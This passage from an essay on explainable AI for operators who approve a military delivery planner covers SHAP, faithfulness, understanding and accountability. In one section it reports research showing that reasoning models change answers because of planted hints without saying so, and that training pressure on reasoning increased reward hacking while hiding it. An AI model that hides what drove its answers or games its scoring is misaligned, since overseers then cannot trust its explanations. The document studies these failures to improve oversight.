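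SHAP would rank rain first if its baseline were a dry road and a light load, while LIME would rank the load first if it examined only conditions very close to today's. Both rankings are accurate, but SHAP's explains why today's journey is slow, and LIME's shows what the operator could change to speed it up. A method's ranking can also change with its settings. For example, rain's contribution would fall to zero if SHAP compared today with other wet days.

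A contract that requires a chart of "the most important factors" should name the method and the baseline, just as it should name the formula for an interval. If two methods meant to answer the same question disagree, test staff can change the disputed input and rerun the original model.

### Language models that leave out what moved them

A language model can put a planner's results into words, or it can recommend a plan itself and give reasons for it. Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer. This working may leave out something that affected the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

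To test for omissions, researchers add a hint that points to a particular answer and see whether the model switches to it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports such tests on 12 reasoning models. Averaged across hint types, the least susceptible model changed 20.2% of its answers and the most susceptible changed 44.6%. Hints that played on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, were one of the two most effective types. In an operations room, an operator might give such a hint by remarking that the valley road looks best.

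*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer of a model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers then looked for mentions of the hint:

| | Mentioned in the answer | Not mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the working | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Not mentioned in the working | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. In about 82% of those cases, the hint appeared in the working, so an investigator with the full record could have found it. The 82% figure may be too high, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it determined the answer.

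A model's written reasoning can also become less informative if training penalizes what it contains. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on this reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the change.

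The run was not part of any production model, so these figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. But they are a warning to anyone who plans to train a model on operators' ratings of its explanations. The model might learn to leave out reasons that operators dislike while still acting on those reasons.

A safer design keeps the language model out of the calculation. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes a chatbot in which ordinary programs generate the explanation. The language model only interprets the user's question, chooses which program to run and words the reply. A delivery system could generate explanations from the planner's logged values in the same way, and another program could check that every number in the reply matches the log. These measures make false explanations less likely, but people can still misunderstand what they are told.

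### Thinking that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, and then to explain step by step how the devices worked. After trying to explain them, people rated their understanding lower.

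A short explanation on a screen could create the same illusion. Xuan and colleagues cite researchers who argue that simplified explanations of single predictions lead people to overestimate how well they understand the whole model. An operator who reads "shortest average time" may feel that they fully understand the planner. An instructor could reveal what the operator doesn't understand by asking them to describe, from start to finish, how the planner would handle a tighter deadline.

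Xuan and colleagues studied what people do when an explanation lacks the information they want. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact about them changed. All nine used the slope or shape of the curves to judge which facts had mattered most to the actual score, although the curves do not show this. The delivery software could mislead in the same way. A graph showing that heavy loads slow Robot A sharply does not mean that the load matters today, because today's load may be light.

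Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because reading them correctly depends on details they hide. Showing participants more explanations did not solve the problem. When they saw three types side by side, they often settled on one they found intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed.

In a second study, 316 people answered questions about one of two types of explanation. Some questions had the correct answer "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this:

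| What participants used beforehand | Chart of each fact's contribution | Curves for changing one fact |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation alone | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that pointed out what the explanation could not show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also supplied an explanation that could show it | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The chatbot helped people answer more accurately as well as making them cautious. On the questions that the contribution chart could answer, people scored 67.6% without a chatbot and 80.4% with the fuller one. Nobody had the chatbot during the test, so the benefit lasted after people stopped using it.

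Even so, the best groups missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions, even though they had no deadline and no other vehicles to watch. The session took about 16 minutes with the fuller chatbot and ten without a chatbot, so this kind of help belongs in training. During a mission, one fixed sentence could provide some of the same help: "These average times do not show which robot is more likely to meet the deadline."

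People can also get too little from an explanation. In theory, a chart of contributions shows how confident a model is, because its confidence is low when the positive and negative bars nearly cancel out. Dorsch and Moll think that people without technical knowledge are unlikely to work this out. They cite an experiment in which participants had learned to read the charts, yet a plain sentence stating the model's confidence helped them judge better when to follow the model. Neither format made their final answers significantly more accurate, partly because they and the model tended to struggle with the same cases. The screen should directly show any figure the operator needs.

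### Understanding as an ability

Several philosophers treat understanding as an ability. Alison Hills argues that someone who understands why something is true can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion when the facts are slightly different. Henk de Regt connects scientific understanding with being able to see roughly what a theory implies without calculating it exactly. On either view, an operator who can repeat "the system chose the shortest average time" may still not understand the planner. The operator should also be able to say what the planner will do if a flood slows the valley road.

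For someone who approves recommendations, a practical definition of understanding is the ability to predict what the system will do in new cases and to tell when it will fail. The cases must be new because people can predict familiar ones from memory, just as a sailor can look up high water in a tide table without understanding the moon's role in it.

Some philosophers would object that predicting a system's behavior is not enough for understanding, because a person could learn to predict it reliably without knowing why the system behaves as it does. This distinction matters more to an engineer repairing the planner than to an operator deciding whether to send Robot A.

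### A test with a new deadline

Suppose an operator learns from the 40-minute supply run that Robot B had the better chance of delivering on time, and the next mission has a 36-minute limit. The average travel times have not changed, so the system again recommends Robot A, this time correctly. The limit is now 0.67 standard deviations above Robot A's mean travel time and 0.4 above Robot B's. After allowing for breakdowns, Robot A's chance of success is 0.733 and Robot B's is 0.616.

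An operator who learned only "prefer B" would reject a correct recommendation. One who understood the problem would know that the limit does not affect the system's choice but can change which choice is best. With a 36-minute limit, the operator could see that A is better without a table of the normal distribution. The limit is only one minute above Robot B's average, so even a short delay makes B late, while A has four minutes to spare. B becomes the better choice when the limit reaches about 37.8 minutes, and A becomes better again at about 42.

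An instructor could turn this into a short test:

| Mission | System's choice | Robot A's chance of success | Robot B's chance of success | Is the system right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-minute limit | A | 0.891 | 0.919 | No |
| 36-minute limit | A | 0.733 | 0.616 | Yes |
| 40-minute limit, and a detour raises A's average to 36 minutes | B | 0.733 | 0.919 | Yes |
| 60-minute limit, with the same detour | B | 0.980 | 0.940 | No |

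For each mission, the operator sees the time limit and the facts about the robots, but not the recommendation or the chances of success. They first predict the system's choice, then say whether it would be right. An operator who always chose A, always chose B, always accepted the recommendation or always refused it would get the right robot in exactly two of the four missions, so no such simple habit can pass. Someone who guessed both answers at random would get all four missions right about once in 256 attempts.

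The test should also include a mission on snow, for which the software has no past runs. The correct answer to "which robot is more likely to succeed?" on that mission is "cannot tell". The test should leave out time limits close to 37.8 minutes, where the two robots' chances of success are nearly equal and a wrong answer reveals little about understanding.

This test requires operators to apply what they know about the planner to a mission for which nobody has written a warning, whereas they can pass the approval trial in the model requirement by reading a warning on the screen.

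### Wood's case for familiarity

Wood argues that soldiers need to predict how a system will behave and often do not need an explanation of its behavior. In Wood's view, explanations are most valuable to the engineers who design a system or investigate its faults. A soldier who knows when a weapon will and won't work can use it responsibly without knowing why.

An algorithm can be compared to a military working dog. Nobody can inspect the dog's reasons, but its handler knows how it usually behaves and recognises the situations in which it might not. An animal psychologist may know more about dogs in general but be worse at predicting this one. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby. Wood doubts that a written description would help a stranger much, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone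 who has never seen Buddy's normal sniffing.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes similar preparation for people who work with AI. They would join while developers were still training the system, see its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. They would also help repair and retrain it after missions.

Wood thinks explanations could do harm, because an army might treat explainability as a "check box" and let people who barely know a system take charge of it. It might also assume that training on one explainable system prepares an operator for another.

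Wood's example of what can go wrong is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard. The American warship USS Vincennes shot it down after the ship's crew mistook it for a fighter. Wood argues that the ship's combat system could in principle have been made explainable, but that the causes lay in how the crew worked with it and with other units. But the account Wood quotes also blames "a poor human–machine interface". The case is therefore good evidence that an explanation alone is not enough, but it does little to show that what appears on the screen is unimportant.

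Wood's position is compatible with the four-mission test. A handler who passes the test understands the planner well enough to approve its recommendations, whether they learned from explanations or from practice. It is harder to say whether practice can teach everything a handler needs.

In the supply run, an operator would learn little from routine use. Suppose an operator has approved hundreds of deliveries with a 60-minute limit. The system always chose Robot A, and A was always the better choice, with a 0.980 chance of success against 0.940. The operator would have no reason from this experience to expect a problem with a 40-minute limit.

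Even many missions with a 40-minute limit might not reveal the fault, because the robots' chances of success differ by only 0.028. Each robot would have to make about 1,700 deliveries for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The operator could learn of the fault immediately from one accurate sentence, "the ranking ignores the time limit". The operator could also follow Wood's advice to try to break the system, since entering an impossible deadline would expose the fault in one attempt.

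### Where familiarity runs out

Familiarity with a system helps least in new conditions. Wood accepts that new environments will always be difficult for AI systems, and argues that a good handler knows this and cannot be sure how the system will behave. Knowing this is a reason for caution, but it is not enough to identify which estimates to doubt. On the first day of snow, an operator who knows that the planner's travel times come from dry roads can expect both estimates to be too low, and can ask a patrol which road has more snow. Experience with the planner on dry roads would not help with that.

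Explanations also become less reliable in new conditions. If engineers fitted a simplified model to runs on dry ground, explanations based on it may be as wrong on snow as the estimated travel times. The most useful part of the explanation is then a plain statement of where the numbers came from.

Familiarity is also less dependable with software than with dogs. Wood points out that a fault can spread through a network to many machines at once. An update can also change a planner overnight, so that the handler knows only the old version. Wood recommends dedicated handlers for individual systems or small linked groups. An Allied IMPACT operator could perhaps get to know one planner that well, but would struggle to know all 17 vehicles.

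In a 2026 article, Wood concedes that predicting a system's behaviour takes at least some technical knowledge, and that explanations could help a handler who is already familiar with the system. Explanations could also create a false sense of security, and Wood says only thorough research on real teams can settle the matter. A useful experiment would give one group of operators practice, a second an accurate explanation, and a third both, then test all three in unfamiliar conditions. Until someone does this, it is sensible to provide both practice and explanations, because each catches mistakes that the other would miss.

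### People explain themselves poorly too

Requiring software to provide explanations may set a higher standard than people meet. Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross, describes several experiments in which people gave confident but mistaken reasons for their own choices. In one, participants memorized pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. When they explained why, none of them mentioned the word pair, and they gave reasons such as liking the box.

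In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographs, and the researcher sometimes secretly swapped them. Participants noticed only 25% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily explained why they preferred the person they had not chosen.

Kovite sees the same weakness in war. In 2015, American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing about 40 civilians. Before the strike, a member of the aircraft's crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Forces on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. This assumed that the crew was looking at the right building, which was the point in doubt. Kovite argues that explainable AI could be easier to correct than human reasoning if researchers can make its explanations accurate.

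Language models seem to have difficulty meeting that condition, based on the experiments with hints. Like the people who named Tide, the models often changed their answers because of a cue and then didn't mention the cue in their explanation. Kovite's argument is stronger for a route planner that compares logged numbers, because engineers can change an input and check the result.

The fact that people can misreport their own reasoning is a poor excuse for accepting unfaithful explanations from software. Kovite adds that people can identify what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and plausible, so their explanations are sometimes accurate. A commander also doesn't have to rely on a staff officer's account of their own thinking, because the commander can ask for the map, the timings and the alternatives, and check the plan itself. The operator of the delivery software needs at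 least the same chance to check the plan.

### What an approver must know to be accountable

Gaetjens and colleagues identified a critical gap in Australian defence policy, which lacked an accountability framework for decisions made by and with AI. They also called for better education and training for operators, commanders and developers. Accountability depends on this training because it is unfair to blame operators for missing a fault that nobody taught them to recognise.

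Wood argues that the handler is responsible for what the AI does, just as a dog's handler is responsible for deciding to take off the muzzle. But Wood's ideal handler has helped to train the system, has seen it fail and has the authority to stop it. An operator who has taken a short course and has 18 seconds for each recommendation may have that authority, but lacks the other two advantages. Wood's argument does not justify holding that operator equally responsible.

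Philosophers have traditionally tied responsibility to control over an action and knowledge of what one is doing. For an approver, a fair standard would be what a properly trained person could have found out in the time available, and whether they could have acted on it. Suppose Robot A arrives late at the medical post after a mission with a 40-minute limit:

| What happened before approval | Who should mainly answer for the decision |
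|---|---|
| The screen showed only the average times, and the training did not mention that the ranking ignored the limit | Those who designed and accepted the display and the training |
| The explanation gave a reason that the software had not used | The supplier, and the test staff if they should have caught it |
| The operator had 18 seconds to decide | The commander who set the pace |
| The screen showed that Robot B had the better chance, and the operator had time to read it but approved Robot A without a reason | The operator |

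The late arrival alone does not prove that anyone made a bad decision, since even Robot B would sometimes have failed. Investigators should judge the approval by what the operator could have known beforehand. The operator might have had a good reason to choose A, such as knowing that the ridge track would put B out of action for the next day's evacuation.

The operator needs to know what the ranking compares, which mission limits it leaves out, the conditions in which it has been tested, and what they can do after refusing a plan. They do not need to know the source code or be able to calculate a prediction interval. It would be unfair to blame them for a hidden error inside a neural network that nobody can interpret, but they can be to blame for using it on snow after learning that nobody had tested it there.

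The army can test most of this knowledge with new missions like the four in the table before it puts an operator on duty. An operator who passes, and who has the time and authority to refuse a recommendation, can fairly be held responsible for approving Robot A despite the figures on the screen. If the operator fails and the army assigns them anyway, whoever certified them should be held responsible for mistakes the test predicted.
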